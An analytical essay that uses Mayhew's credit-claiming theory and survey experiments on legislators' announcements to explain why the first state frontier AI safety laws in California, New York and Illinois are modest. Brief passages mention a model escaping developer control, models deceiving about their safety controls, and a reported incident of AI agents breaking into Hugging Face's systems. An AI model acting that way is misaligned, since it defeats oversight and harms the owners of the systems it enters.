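# Credit-claiming incentives behind modest first AI safety bills

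## What does the electoral account of legislators claim, and which AI laws is it applied to?

The electoral connection is David Mayhew's account of how legislators behave. In *Congress* (1974), he asked what members of the US Congress would do if they cared only about winning the next election, and concluded that they would do much of what they actually do. His terms for two of these activities, credit claiming and position taking, are now standard in the study of legislatures.

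Between September 2025 and July 2026, the governors of California, New York and Illinois signed the first three state laws on the safety of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. These laws mainly require developers to publish safety documents and report serious incidents. California's governor had vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. According to the electoral account, the lighter design may have attracted lawmakers partly because a bill's author can take credit for it if the governor signs it, even if its duties are light.

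### The re-election assumption

In the opening chapter of *Congress* (reprinted 2008), Mayhew assumes that members want to win re-election and are, "in their role here as abstractions, interested in nothing else". He concedes that this assumption does "some violence to the facts". A real member may also hold strong convictions about policy or enjoy the work. Mayhew sets those motives aside to see how much behaviour the desire for re-election can explain by itself.

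Wikisum's *Mayhew*, an archived set of graduate students' notes, gives the usual defence of this choice. Members have goals other than re-election, but they must keep their seats to pursue those goals in office. Magazinnik's MIT course, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, lists three goals that the political scientists Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins later added: professional advancement, good policy and majority status for one's party.

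The simplification is a problem when someone applies it to a particular bill. A senator who sincerely fears an AI catastrophe and a senator who is looking for a popular subject might introduce identical bills, so we can't infer their motives from the text. Evidence about motive has to come from decisions the two would make differently, such as what to concede to get the bill signed, or what to do after media coverage ends.

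The argument also assumes that members want to stay in office. Mayhew cited turnover figures showing that, over the century before he wrote, a growing share of each Congress had sought and won re-election. He noted that members of some other assemblies do not stay for long.

The other premise is that members believe their own conduct affects the election result. Mayhew wrote that it was "extraordinarily difficult to say" how much favours to constituents count at the polls, but he thought it would be hard to find a member who waited for precise information before supplying them. The account therefore depends on what politicians believe about voters, and it could describe sponsors of AI laws correctly even if almost no voter had heard of those laws.

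### Advertising, credit claiming and position taking

Three activities follow from the assumption. The first, advertising, means spreading one's name favourably among constituents through messages with little or no issue content. A typical example is a newsletter with a photograph of the member at a school fair. Researchers questioned 158 House members in the mid-1960s and found that 121 regularly sent newsletters home. One estimate for 1974 put congressional mail at about 900,000 pieces per member. Advertising matters least of the three for the AI laws, because a safety bill is all issue content.

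Credit claiming means acting so that others believe one is personally responsible for something desirable that government did, as when a member of Congress announces money for a new bridge. In Mayhew's account, the audience reasons that someone who can make pleasing things happen should stay in office and make more of them happen. Credit depends on individual accomplishment, so each of the 535 members has to find some piece of government's work that an audience will plausibly trace to one person.

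The usual solution is what he calls a particularised benefit. It goes to a specific person, group or place, and is small enough that one member can be recognised as its source. It also appears to be given case by case, with the member helping to decide who gets it, unlike a social security cheque, which is sent under a general rule. Examples include dams and finding a pensioner's missing payment. A member may get credit for a dam even without having had any part in building it.

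Credit is harder to claim on large matters. If a member tells a crowd that he is responsible for a bill to curb inflation, hardly anyone will believe him. Many colleagues also supported the bill, so any credit has to be shared, and ordinary voters can't easily check who did what. Mayhew concludes that members probably gain little from claiming credit on large matters before broad electorates.

He allows an important exception for specialised subjects. A member who works on such a subject in committee can believably claim credit with a small audience that follows the details. In the 1960s the postal employees' unions watched the two post office committees closely and gave money and volunteer work to members who helped them on pay. Unlike a dam, a law on frontier AI delivers nothing to any particular district. But it has a named author and a small, attentive audience, so it is closer to the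 postal bills than to a promise about inflation.

Position taking means publicly stating a view that an audience likes, whether or not any result follows. A politician can do this through a speech against a war or a vote. In early 1973, 76 senators backed a provision to block trade concessions to the Soviet Union until it let Jews emigrate without paying high exit fees. One of them said there was no political advantage in not signing. According to Wikisum's notes, except where particularised benefits are involved, members gain from taking a position, not from passing or implementing a law, so they have little electoral reason to care whether the law works well.

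Mayhew calls introducing bills a difficult borderline case but, on balance, classifies it as position taking. If a bill passes, its sponsor can claim credit, though constituents may not recognize this. One House member told an interviewer that he had gone home pleased to have sponsored an act, but found that people didn't grasp his role in it. They did understand that the act might help them, so he stopped mentioning his role and stressed his support for the act instead.

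Legislators can claim credit only if government does something, so credit claiming gives a sponsor a reason to prefer a bill that can become law. Position taking requires no law, and a strong bill that the governor vetoes may serve it well. Mayhew cites James Vardaman, a Mississippi senator who campaigned for years on repealing the Fifteenth Amendment, the constitutional ban on denying the vote by race. The political scientist V. O. Key called that proposal an ideal campaign issue because it was "utterly hopeless". If position taking were the only electoral incentive, legislators would have no electoral reason to move from SB 1047 to a milder bill.

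Almost anything a legislator does in public can be called position taking, and an account that fits every act cannot be proven wrong. The narrower claim about credit is easier to test and therefore more useful. It implies that sponsors will accept a weaker bill to get it enacted, that they will publicize their own part in the result, and that some audience whose support matters to them will believe them.

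The account also covers how new issues spread. It holds that most members do best to keep their old positions and adopt new ones very cautiously. Members at risk of losing their seats have more reason to gamble, as Senator Warren Magnuson did when he took up consumer protection after a surprisingly narrow win in 1962. Other politicians then look at election results to see whether the new position wins votes. In 1937 a bill on wages and hours was stuck in a House committee. After two candidates who had campaigned on it won Senate primaries, members rushed to sign the petition that forced it out of committee.

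Politicians also draw lessons from defeats. After Senator Joseph Tydings lost in 1970, he tended to blame the gun lobby, and one of his strategists remarked that nobody in his right mind would take on gun control again. Mayhew retells these anecdotes, which are better evidence of what politicians concluded from an election than of what decided it. Still, they indicate how one or two races involving sponsors of AI laws could influence many legislators who never met those sponsors.

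### From Congress to state capitals

Much of this also applies to state legislators, who need votes, money and volunteers and put their names on bills. The problem of numbers is smaller because California has 120 legislators, New York 213 and Illinois 177. The problem of information is probably at least as large, since few voters follow a state legislature closely.

The account fits legislators with term limits less well. California caps a legislator's total service at twelve years, while New York and Illinois have no cap. Mayhew's assumption that legislators seek re-election, as he worded it, does not cover someone who cannot run again for the same seat. Many of these legislators still want a different office, as do some who face no limit. Scott Wiener, the California senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law in the state Assembly, both ran for the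 US House of Representatives in 2026. The voters and donors who mattered to them were those of the next office. The account covers such cases if "re-election" is read as "election to the next office", but that reading makes it harder to refute.

Governors differ more from the legislators Mayhew describes. He remarks that if Congress had a single member, that member would get the credit or blame for what the government did as a whole. A governor is closer to that position than any legislator, because one person visibly signs or vetoes a bill.

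The veto also gives the governor a say in the text. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a "chapter amendment", a follow-up bill that revises a law after signature. She signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A sponsor who wants credit for a law must therefore satisfy a governor who has a different electorate and will share the credit. Governors may also be considering a run for national office. California's Gavin Newsom reached his two-term limit in 2026 and could not run for governor again.

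### The four bills

"Sponsor" here means the legislator who introduces a bill. In California the word also covers outside groups that promote one. For example, a California Assembly committee analysis lists Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as sponsors of SB 53. The table shows the New York act as amended.

| Bill and outcome | Sponsor | Main duties | Maximum civil penalty | Missing, compared with SB 1047 |
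|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California. Vetoed 29 September 2024 | Sen. Scott Wiener | Safety protocol before training; means to shut a model down completely; no release at unreasonable risk of critical harm; yearly outside audit; incident reports within 72 hours | For violations causing harm or an imminent threat: 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, then 30% | – |
| SB 53, California. Signed 29 September 2025 | Sen. Scott Wiener | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | Shutdown duty, limit on release, outside audit, penalties scaled to training cost |
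| RAISE Act, New York. Signed 19 December 2025, amended March 2026 | Sen. Andrew Gounardes, Assemblymember Alex Bores | Framework and model reports as in SB 53; incident reports within 72 hours; file ownership details with a state office and pay towards its costs | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | As for SB 53 |
| SB 315, Illinois. Signed 6 July 2026 | Sen. Mary Edly-Allen, Rep. Daniel Didech | Framework, model reports and whistleblower protection as in SB 53; incident reports within 72 hours; yearly outside audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Shutdown duty, limit on release, penalties scaled to training cost |

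The three enacted laws share most of their wording. Each applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on "large" developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

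The central duty in California's statute, whose enacted text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), is for a large developer to publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. They include the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company. The statute does not set a level of safety that a model must reach. The developer writes its own framework and must then comply with it, so it can be penalized for skipping a certain test only if its framework promised that test.

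New York kept this design and tightened parts of it. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles the same ten subjects, and it creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to administer the law. But according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment also made the fines much smaller. A first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million, where the original bill allowed $10 million, and the limit for repeat violations is $3 million instead of $30 million.

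Illinois went furthest of the three states, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out its yearly audit as the significant step beyond the other two. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other, and it forbids payment that depends on the result. The developer must publish the audit report with appropriate redactions. The auditor checks compliance, including compliance with the developer's own framework, but the audit provision does not require the auditor to judge whether that framework is strict enough to prevent a disaster.

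### What "modest" means

A modest bill here means one that mainly requires disclosure and incident reporting. It does not require approval before release or outside audits, and it does not create broad new liability. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act fit this definition. SB 315 fits except that it requires outside audits, so it is best treated as a stronger version of the same design. SB 1047 would have forbidden some releases outright, which none of the three enacted laws does, though it would not have required developers to get a state permit.

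The size of the penalties supports the same conclusion. SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so its maximum penalty for a first harmful violation would have started at about $10 million and risen with the cost of the model. SB 53's maximum of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold, and far less for the largest companies. The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53's opening findings that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, and the law made that practice compulsory and more uniform.

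"Modest" describes the legal duties, not how hard the bills were to pass or how much good they will do. A promise that an attorney general can enforce is different from a voluntary one that a company can drop without consequence, and incident reports may give officials information they would otherwise lack. Someone who thinks governments first need to learn what is happening inside these companies could reasonably see disclosure as the most valuable step available.

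Supporters presented the laws as important. California's governor called SB 53 "first-in-the-nation" in a press release quoted by Morrison Foerster (2025), Hochul called the RAISE Act "nation-leading" in her announcement, and Illinois Senate Democrats described SB 315, the third such state law, as a "landmark law" and the first of its kind in the country. These laws can still be modest, since a law can come first and demand little. A politician who wants credit may care more about being first than about the size of the penalties.

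The electoral account gives no clear prediction about what happens after a first law. A sponsor who already has a law to point to might see little gain in a second fight with the same opponents. But Mayhew also reports a belief among members that they must supply benefits regularly just to hold their ground, which would push a sponsor to keep supplying them. The statutes also create occasions to revisit them. California's Department of Technology must recommend yearly, from January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions, and the agencies in New York and Illinois must include any recommended changes to the law in yearly reports that begin in 2028 and 2029.

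Why do modest bills on frontier AI appeal to lawmakers, and does a lawmaker who has taken credit for one put less effort into the next?

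## What is there to claim credit for when a law aims to prevent rare disasters?

A legislator who passes a law to keep AI models from helping someone build a biological weapon has nothing to show people that compares to a new bridge, because if the law works, no attack takes place. Mayhew thought that legislators earn credit mainly for small, local favours. His reasons apply especially strongly to such a law and help explain how its backers talk about it.

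### Dams, post offices and general policy

Mayhew quotes a Democrat on the House Public Works Committee who said of constituents, "They've got to see something," and listed dams, post offices and highways. The sums can be tiny. A Senate aide said that when a senator's office gets somebody $25 from the Social Security Administration, the recipient tells his neighbours, and the story grows until the senator has single-handedly found $2,500 for a constituent close to starvation.

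The small scale of a particularised benefit also makes it clear whom to thank, because other members seem indifferent or hostile to it. A legislator from the far end of the state doesn't care about this town's post office, so the local member has no rival for the credit. With general policy, no single member can claim the credit in this way. Mayhew remarks in a note that students always ask which bills the senators running for president have passed, and that "there is no unembarrassing answer".

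By this test, a frontier AI law is general policy. If SB 53 lowers the chance of a catastrophe, it benefits everyone in California and most people outside it, including those who opposed the bill, so no one receives a separate benefit to thank a senator for.

One part of SB 53 does resemble a public works project: a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for start-ups and researchers that was also in SB 1047. *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025), from Economic Security California Action, one of the groups that promoted the bill, mentions access to computing power before the safety requirements. But the consortium's task is to develop a framework for creating the cluster, so there was no cluster to show anyone when the governor signed the bill.

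### Symbolic laws

When many people share responsibility for a policy, Mayhew expects voters to fall back on politicians' positions to decide whom to support. A voter who knows nothing about how a legislature works can still tell whether a politician is on the right side.

We can therefore expect legislatures to pass some laws mainly for what those laws express. In the second half of the book, he calls an act purely symbolic if it states an attitude but orders nothing. He also calls laws symbolic when they order a result that Congress then does little to bring about. Legislators have reason to pass such laws because, as he wrote in 2001, "politicians often get rewarded for taking positions rather than achieving effects" (quoted in Highton and Rocca, *Beyond the Roll-Call Arena*, 2005).

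None of the three AI laws is symbolic in the pure sense, because each requires things an official can check, such as a document on a website or a report within 72 hours. They could still become symbolic in the looser sense if attorneys general never enforce them or legislators lose interest in the reports, and nobody can tell from the statutes whether that will happen.

### Arnold's chain of traceability

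In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argued that voters can reward a legislator for a policy's results only if they notice an effect, link it to a government action, and link that action to something the legislator visibly did. He called this traceability. For a new bridge, the effect is a shorter drive to work, the action is the vote to fund the bridge, and the legislator's visible contribution is the announcement with his name on it.

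Suppose a frontier AI developer has promised in its published framework to test each new model for the ability to help with biological weapons. SB 53 makes that promise enforceable, so the company runs the test during a busy month when it might otherwise have skipped it. It finds a problem and adds safeguards. A year later someone asks the model for help with a pathogen, gets nothing useful and gives up. The law has worked, but although its author and signing date are on record, voters have noticed no effect to trace back to them.

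Counting disasters wouldn't help much either, because a governor could serve a full term and see almost no evidence of whether the law works. Suppose, with invented figures, that the law halves the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, which would be a great success. The chance of four years without a catastrophe would rise only from about 96 per cent to 98 per cent. An observer who initially thought the law equally likely to halve the risk or do nothing would, after four years without one, put the probability that it works at about 50.5 per cent.

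If a catastrophe happens, everyone sees it, but it looks like a failure of the law. The law's sponsor can then claim at most to have warned of it.

Specialists can trace some effects that the public can't. An advocate who follows AI policy can find a safety framework on a developer's website and know which senator's bill made it compulsory. But even this small audience can't trace the bill's effect on the disaster that the framework is supposed to help prevent.

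Politicians appear to care more about traceability than voters do. *The effect of policy traceability on legislative incentives*, a preprint, reports two survey experiments on how a policy's attributes affect legislators' and the public's preferences. Elites responded to the traceability of both the policy and the problem, meaning whether people can link the problem itself to something elites did. Prospective voters were indifferent to both, though the two groups had similar preferences on other attributes. These results fit an explanation based on what politicians believe about elections. But if legislators pay attention to traceability, it is harder to explain why they would choose to work on preventing rare disasters.

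Sponsors may be able to claim credit partly for how a law distributes costs. According to the student notes in Wikisum's *Arnold*, Arnold's book starts from a conflict between legislators, who want policies with concentrated benefits and diffuse costs, and voters, who want diffuse benefits and perhaps concentrated costs. A frontier AI law fits what voters want, because its benefits are for everyone and its costs fall on a few very large companies. Sponsors may also offer voters something more visible than the absence of a disaster.

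### The enactment as the achievement

Politicians can claim credit for the law itself. A bill signing is a public event with a date and photographs, and the bill's author usually stands near the governor. If a politician presents the signing as the achievement, voters can give credit for it without seeing any effect of the law.

Calling a law "first in the nation" makes this claim stronger. Only one state can be the first to pass an AI safety law, so a general policy described this way has some of the scarcity of a local project such as a dam. A claim to be first is also easy to check, unlike a claim to have reduced the risk of a biological attack.

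Credit claiming and position taking become hard to separate when listeners can't judge what a law accomplishes. A senator who says "I passed the first AI safety law" is claiming credit for an action, but these listeners have little to approve of except the position that someone should hold AI companies to account.

SB 1047 shows what credit a legislator can still claim when a bill fails. After Governor Newsom vetoed it, Senator Scott Wiener's office called the bill "landmark" and its safeguards "first-in-the-nation" in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. Wiener could still claim credit for his stance and for the bill's originality, but to claim that he had got something done, he needed a bill that Newsom would sign.

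Politicians can also claim a "first" by narrowing the category. The European Union's AI Act already required companies to disclose their safety plans to a government agency when Senator Scott Wiener's office issued *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a release published while SB 53 awaited signature. The release conceded that SB 53's disclosures would be "more high level" but pointed out that they would be public. It also claimed a world first for the duty to report certain deceptive behaviour by AI systems. Illinois had the third state law but was the first to require yearly outside audits. In 2026 California Senator Jerry McNerney, who had no part in SB 53, announced another first, a framework for independent assessments of AI risk, in his office's release *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

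### What the governors and sponsors said

If this reasoning is right, politicians announcing these laws should talk about being first and about where they stand, and say little about how much safer anyone will be. Their public statements provide a rough test. The statements by Newsom and Wiener come from the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Hochul's remarks on the RAISE Act come from Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) and from CIO Dive, and those by Bores and Gounardes come from the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025).

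In *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, Dougherty (2026) reported the speeches at the signing of SB 315. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) and KOGO's *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Law* (2026) include further remarks by Illinois governor JB Pritzker. Illinois Senate Democrats published Edly-Allen's statement.

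| Politician and law | First or leading | Safety with innovation | Leadership over Washington | Measurable effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom, SB 53 | "first-in-the-nation" | The law "strikes that balance" | In the release, though not in his own quotation: SB 53 fills a gap left by federal failure | None |
| Wiener, SB 53 | California as "a global leader" | Leadership on both "technology innovation and safety" | Not in his statement | None; guardrails to "understand and reduce risk" |
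| Hochul, RAISE Act | "once again leading the nation" | Not in the remarks quoted | "the federal government lags behind" | None |
| Bores, RAISE Act | The law "raised the floor" for AI safety legislation | Use AI's opportunities while managing its risks | Defeated President Trump's attempt to stop the bill | None |
| Gounardes, RAISE Act | "we can lead in both" | Innovation and safety need not be "at odds" | Not in his statement | None; "an enormous win for the safety of our communities" |
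| Pritzker, SB 315 | Illinois is "stepping up" | "innovation with security" | Congress and the president are "unwilling" to act | None |
| Edly-Allen, SB 315 | An opportunity "to lead the nation" | "balancing the great promise of AI with its potential harms" | "not willing to wait for Congress to act" | None; safeguards before "a preventable catastrophe" |

All seven made some claim to leadership, and none estimated how far the law would reduce any risk. The many figures in the California release describe the state's AI industry. California is home to 32 of the top 50 AI companies and had 15.7 per cent of US AI job postings in 2024, when the Bay Area attracted more than half of the world's venture funding for AI start-ups. The New York release uses figures to compare the terms of its law with California's, such as the deadline for reporting incidents.

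No law has measurable effects on the day a governor signs it, so the credit that sponsors claim later is more informative. In September 2026, nearly a year after Newsom signed SB 53, the sponsors of all three laws wrote jointly to the AI companies. The accompanying release, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026), credited them with writing "the nation's first AI safety laws" and the three strongest at state level. It gave no example of a company acting differently because of those laws. It cited a recent incident in which OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The lawmakers called such behaviour "a warning shot". An incident like this makes the danger visible and makes the people who warned of it look right, but it does not show that their laws work.

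At the Illinois signing, Representative Daniel Didech also tried to make the danger visible. Dougherty quotes him as saying that there had already been an "AI-inspired mass shooting" and an attack on a municipal water utility that used AI systems. He did not say that SB 315 would have prevented either.

The claims to balance safety with innovation closely match Mayhew's observation that politicians look for wording that offends nobody when constituents disagree or their views are unclear. He noted that in the late 1960s only a congressman who was bad at politics lacked an inoffensive statement on Vietnam. When Newsom signed SB 53, Gounardes and Bores praised it in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores* (2025) as "pro-safety and pro-innovation", two aims that hardly anyone opposes. A light law makes the phrase easier to defend, because a politician can point out that it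 bans no product and that some AI companies support it.

New York's sponsors were more combative. In their release, they said they had won despite "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms", and Bores told Axios that they had beaten "last-ditch attempts from AI oligarchs" to wipe out the bill. Having an opponent helps sponsors claim credit because it suggests that the law would not have passed without them, much as a particularised benefit looks like one member's work when colleagues seem indifferent or hostile. Axios also reported that lobbyists had negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to SB 53, while the sponsors had won stronger rules on incident reporting. In their release, the sponsors mentioned the attempts to water the bill down but not the concessions.

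Illinois's SB 315 faced less opposition. Only five senators voted against it, the House passed it unanimously, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Pritzker instead cast Washington as the opponent, saying that many there were "captive to special interests".

The statements also show politicians dividing the credit. The California release traces SB 53 to a report by experts Newsom had convened, and in it Wiener thanks the governor for his leadership. Illinois Senate Democrats called SB 315 "Senator Mary Edly-Allen's landmark law", whereas the joint release of September 2026 named Didech as the law's author. Edly-Allen signed the accompanying letter. Few voters would notice such differences, but lobbyists and advocates would, and they are the attentive specialists for whom Mayhew made his exception. Anthropic's head of state and local government relations commended Pritzker, Edly-Allen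 and Didech by name, and Economic Security California Action credited Wiener and three advocacy groups, itself included, with leading the campaign for SB 53.

These statements are weak evidence of motive. Press offices call many laws historic, so a fair test would compare these releases with those for laws whose effects are easy to see. A sponsor who cared only about preventing catastrophes would also stress that a law was the first, hoping other states would copy it. The statements are better evidence of what sponsors can claim credit for, which is mostly the law itself and the stance behind it.

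### Hurley's objection

This argument is easy to apply too broadly. Hurley (2001), in *David Mayhew's Congress*, wrote that the idea of position taking had had an "insidious" influence on the study of Congress because it allows scholars to interpret almost any work on policy as symbolic. Some had applied the label to bills that passed by wide margins, and others to bills whose authors knew they would fail. Reading policy work this way makes the theory untestable and lets scholars dismiss any study of whether legislators try to give constituents the policies they want.

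The AI bills illustrate Hurley's point. One could call SB 315 symbolic because almost nobody voted against it, and SB 1047 symbolic because it never became law. Hurley also complained that scholars had neglected the possibility that members take positions to change public opinion. A sponsor who warns of catastrophes may be trying to persuade people who have not thought about the subject, rather than repeating what voters already believe.

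Researchers have partly answered the charge that the idea is untestable. Highton and Rocca studied what members of the 101st Congress said about abortion outside recorded votes. Whether members spoke up depended on how divided and how extreme constituency opinion was, and on how well it matched their own views. The data could have contradicted that prediction because members were free to stay silent, as most legislators are on frontier AI.

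Even so, calling an act symbolic tells us little about whether the legislator means it. LegBranch's *Honest messengers* found no systematic difference between members' records on credible policy votes and their records on all votes, including hundreds held only to send a message. The researchers drew the uncomfortable conclusion that messaging may be what matters on both kinds of vote.

A better reply to Hurley separates the motive for a law from its effect. Mayhew's theory is about what rewards legislators. A senator may write a bill purely to get into Congress, but a company that ignores the resulting law will still have to pay the fine. SB 53's rule on deceptive AI systems is an example. If a developer finds in routine tests that a model gives deceptive information about how well its safety controls work, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, the company must tell the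 state. Officials may therefore learn of results that the company could otherwise have kept to itself, whatever Wiener hoped to gain by calling the rule a world first.

Companies can change what they do without reducing risk. Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI, helped to shape SB 315 and called it "a huge step forward". But he told Dougherty that a company could promise to do A, B, C and D, do all four, have the evaluator confirm it, and still release something risky. The sponsors can claim credit for the country's first audit requirement whether or not the law reduces risk, so the credit alone gives them little reason to find out whether the standards were strict enough.

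## Do voters reward a small achievement as much as a large one?

The sponsors of the AI laws can claim credit for being first, regardless of how the laws affect the risk. A law's strictness affects that credit only if the people they want to impress can tell a strict law from a light one and care about the difference. No published experiment appears to have tested this with AI laws, but political scientists have tested it with local spending, where size is easy to vary because a grant has a dollar amount.

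In *How Words and Money Cultivate a Personal Vote* (2012), Grimmer, Messing and Westwood argued, against a common assumption, that constituents lack the information and motivation to support their representative in proportion to the money spent in the district, so credit also depends on what legislators tell them. Grimmer, Westwood and Messing developed the argument through a series of experiments in *The Impression of Influence* (2013). They wrote fictitious announcements modelled on real press releases, varied the details at random, and asked readers what they thought of the legislator.

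They first checked that claiming credit does more than make a name familiar. They recruited 462 people to try out a Facebook application that supposedly connected constituents with their representatives. For five days, some participants received messages in which their own representative claimed credit for spending, some received messages that only advertised the representative's name, and some received nothing. A survey the next day showed that the credit claims had made people think their representative was better at bringing money to the district, which also raised their overall opinion of the representative.

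### Many small grants or one large one

Grimmer and colleagues used emails for their main comparison between frequency and size. They recruited 1,001 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, again under the pretext of testing an application. The emails seemed to come from each participant's own representative and announced grants, such as those for training and equipment at local fire departments.

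Participants received either one email or one a day for five days. The sums were either small or a hundred times larger. The day after the last email, participants rated the representative in a survey. The table shows the average ratings of how effective the representative was at passing legislation that benefits the district.

| Emails received | Total claimed | Average rating for passing legislation |
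|---|---|---|
| One | $15,000 | 4.24 |
| One | $1.5 million | 4.43 |
| Five | $176,000 | 4.72 |
| Five | $17.6 million | 4.86 |

Five small announcements raised a representative's ratings more than one large one, although together they totalled only about 12 per cent as much money. The gap was 0.30 points on the question in the table and 0.41 points on a seven-point scale of effectiveness at delivering money. On a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), it was 5.6 points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 10.2).

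The emails announced grants and made no claim about bills, yet a representative who seemed to be bringing in money also came to look like a better lawmaker. The ratings in the table are therefore useful for thinking about laws.

Grant size did make some difference. Among people who received one email, the larger grant raised the rating for delivering money by 0.33 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. It raised the thermometer score by only 1.6 points, and that increase could easily be due to chance.

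At the end of the survey, the researchers asked participants to recall how much money the representative had claimed. The four groups' average answers were in the right order, so people had noticed that some sums were much bigger. But the group that received five large announcements remembered only 13.5 per cent of the true total, while the group that received five small ones remembered 41 per cent.

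Grimmer and colleagues conclude that people are bad at adding up sums and that, even when they roughly remember a sum, they don't know what it means for a fire department.

The book also calculates that the small, frequent announcements produced 90 times as much extra warmth per dollar as the large, frequent ones. That ratio is so high mostly because the small announcements involved far less money. The group with five large announcements gave the warmest ratings, by a small margin. A safer conclusion is that the number of announcements mattered more than the amounts.

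Each email in the experiment announced new money, so participants who received five emails heard about five achievements. The experiment didn't test what happens when a representative announces the same achievement five times, so its results apply better to a legislator who passes several small laws than to one who passes a single small law and keeps mentioning it.

### The size of the sum

Three other experiments each used a single message and varied the sum. In the first, 2,020 people in an online sample matched to the US census read a short news story about a representative who had secured a federal grant to hire and train police officers. The researchers blacked out the representative's name and drew the grant amount at random between $10,000 and $10 million. Each reader saw only one figure.

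Ratings on the feeling thermometer started at 43.2 for a grant of $10,000, which would hardly cover training one officer. They rose to 53.7 at about $1.4 million, but another $8.6 million added less than one point.

Readers could evidently recognise a very small grant. To test that result, Grimmer and colleagues ran a second version with 1,000 new participants and a grant for local roads. They focused on sums between $10,000 and $2.5 million, the range in which ratings had risen before, and found that the amount made no detectable difference to ratings.

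About a tenth of these participants instead read that the representative had announced the winner of an art contest for school-age children. A representative who claimed credit for roads scored 6.1 points higher than one who congratulated the contest winner. The advantage was 7.6 points when the grant was under $500,000 and 5.7 points when it was over $2 million.

When the researchers asked, only 15 per cent of participants called the road spending wasteful, and an extra million dollars raised that share by about two percentage points. Objections to waste therefore seem unlikely to have masked a reward for larger grants from other participants. Nearly three-quarters thought the spending would make a difference to the district, almost regardless of the sum.

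The third experiment, with 1,074 participants, compared grants of $50,000 and $20 million. Compared with the art contest, claiming credit for the smaller grant raised approval of the representative by 31 percentage points, and claiming credit for the larger one raised it by 27.

The fines in the AI laws are similarly hard for voters to judge. New York's amendment cut the RAISE Act's maximum fine for a first violation by $9 million, and in the police experiment a difference nearly that large had almost no effect on ratings. A voter who hears only that companies face fines of up to a million dollars may well think this is a lot, because few people know how much that sum matters to a company with billions in revenue. But the parallel is only a reasonable guess, because a fine punishes someone else, while a grant benefits the voter's own area.

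These experiments share some limits. Grimmer and colleagues acknowledge that Mechanical Turk participants are less representative of the country than the census-matched sample. In the stories, no opponent said the grant was too small, and the experiments measured ratings rather than votes.

The researchers also looked for this pattern outside their experiments, measuring how often real House members claimed credit in press releases and surveying constituents about them. Where a member's share of credit-claiming releases was 15 percentage points higher, constituents' thermometer ratings were about 2.1 points higher, after adjusting for party, ideology and social background. The confidence interval runs from just above zero to 4.2. The relationship is modest and could partly reflect other differences between members, but it is in the same direction as the experimental results.

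### Asking for money and getting it

The census-matched sample also took part in an experiment on whether success matters. Everyone except a control group read what looked like a recent news article about one of their two senators. In the article, the senator had secured money for local road projects, had requested it, or only planned to request it. Some versions gave the sum as $84 million, while others mentioned only "support".

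Reading one of the six articles raised the senator's job approval by 11 percentage points and their thermometer rating by an average of 5.5 points, about a quarter of the benefit of belonging to the reader's party. Senators who had secured the money gained only 0.2 points more on the thermometer than those who had requested it or planned to.

Readers understood the difference between securing money and requesting it, but they didn't adjust their opinion of the senator to match. Half of those told that the senator had secured $84 million thought their area was likely to receive it, compared with about a third of those who read about a request.

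"Nearly as much credit" is a fair description of the average, though securing money may earn a little more. The confidence interval for that advantage runs from minus 2.6 to plus 3.0 points, and an advantage of two or three points would be substantial next to a total effect of 5.5. In the experiment with 1,074 participants, a stated intention to ask for money raised approval by 28.5 percentage points, and securing it raised approval by 34.4.

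Grimmer and colleagues suggest that rewarding legislators for requesting money, even when the request fails, may encourage more effort. Many requests fail for reasons a legislator can't control, so legislators who received credit only for money that arrived might give up.

If voters can't judge the size of an achievement, a sponsor loses little credit by weakening an AI safety bill. But if they also reward an attempt almost as much as a success, the sponsor gains little credit by getting the weakened bill signed. Scott Wiener would then have received about as much credit for the vetoed SB 1047 as for SB 53. So these experiments explain why a modest law might satisfy voters, but not why a sponsor would give up a stronger bill to get one.

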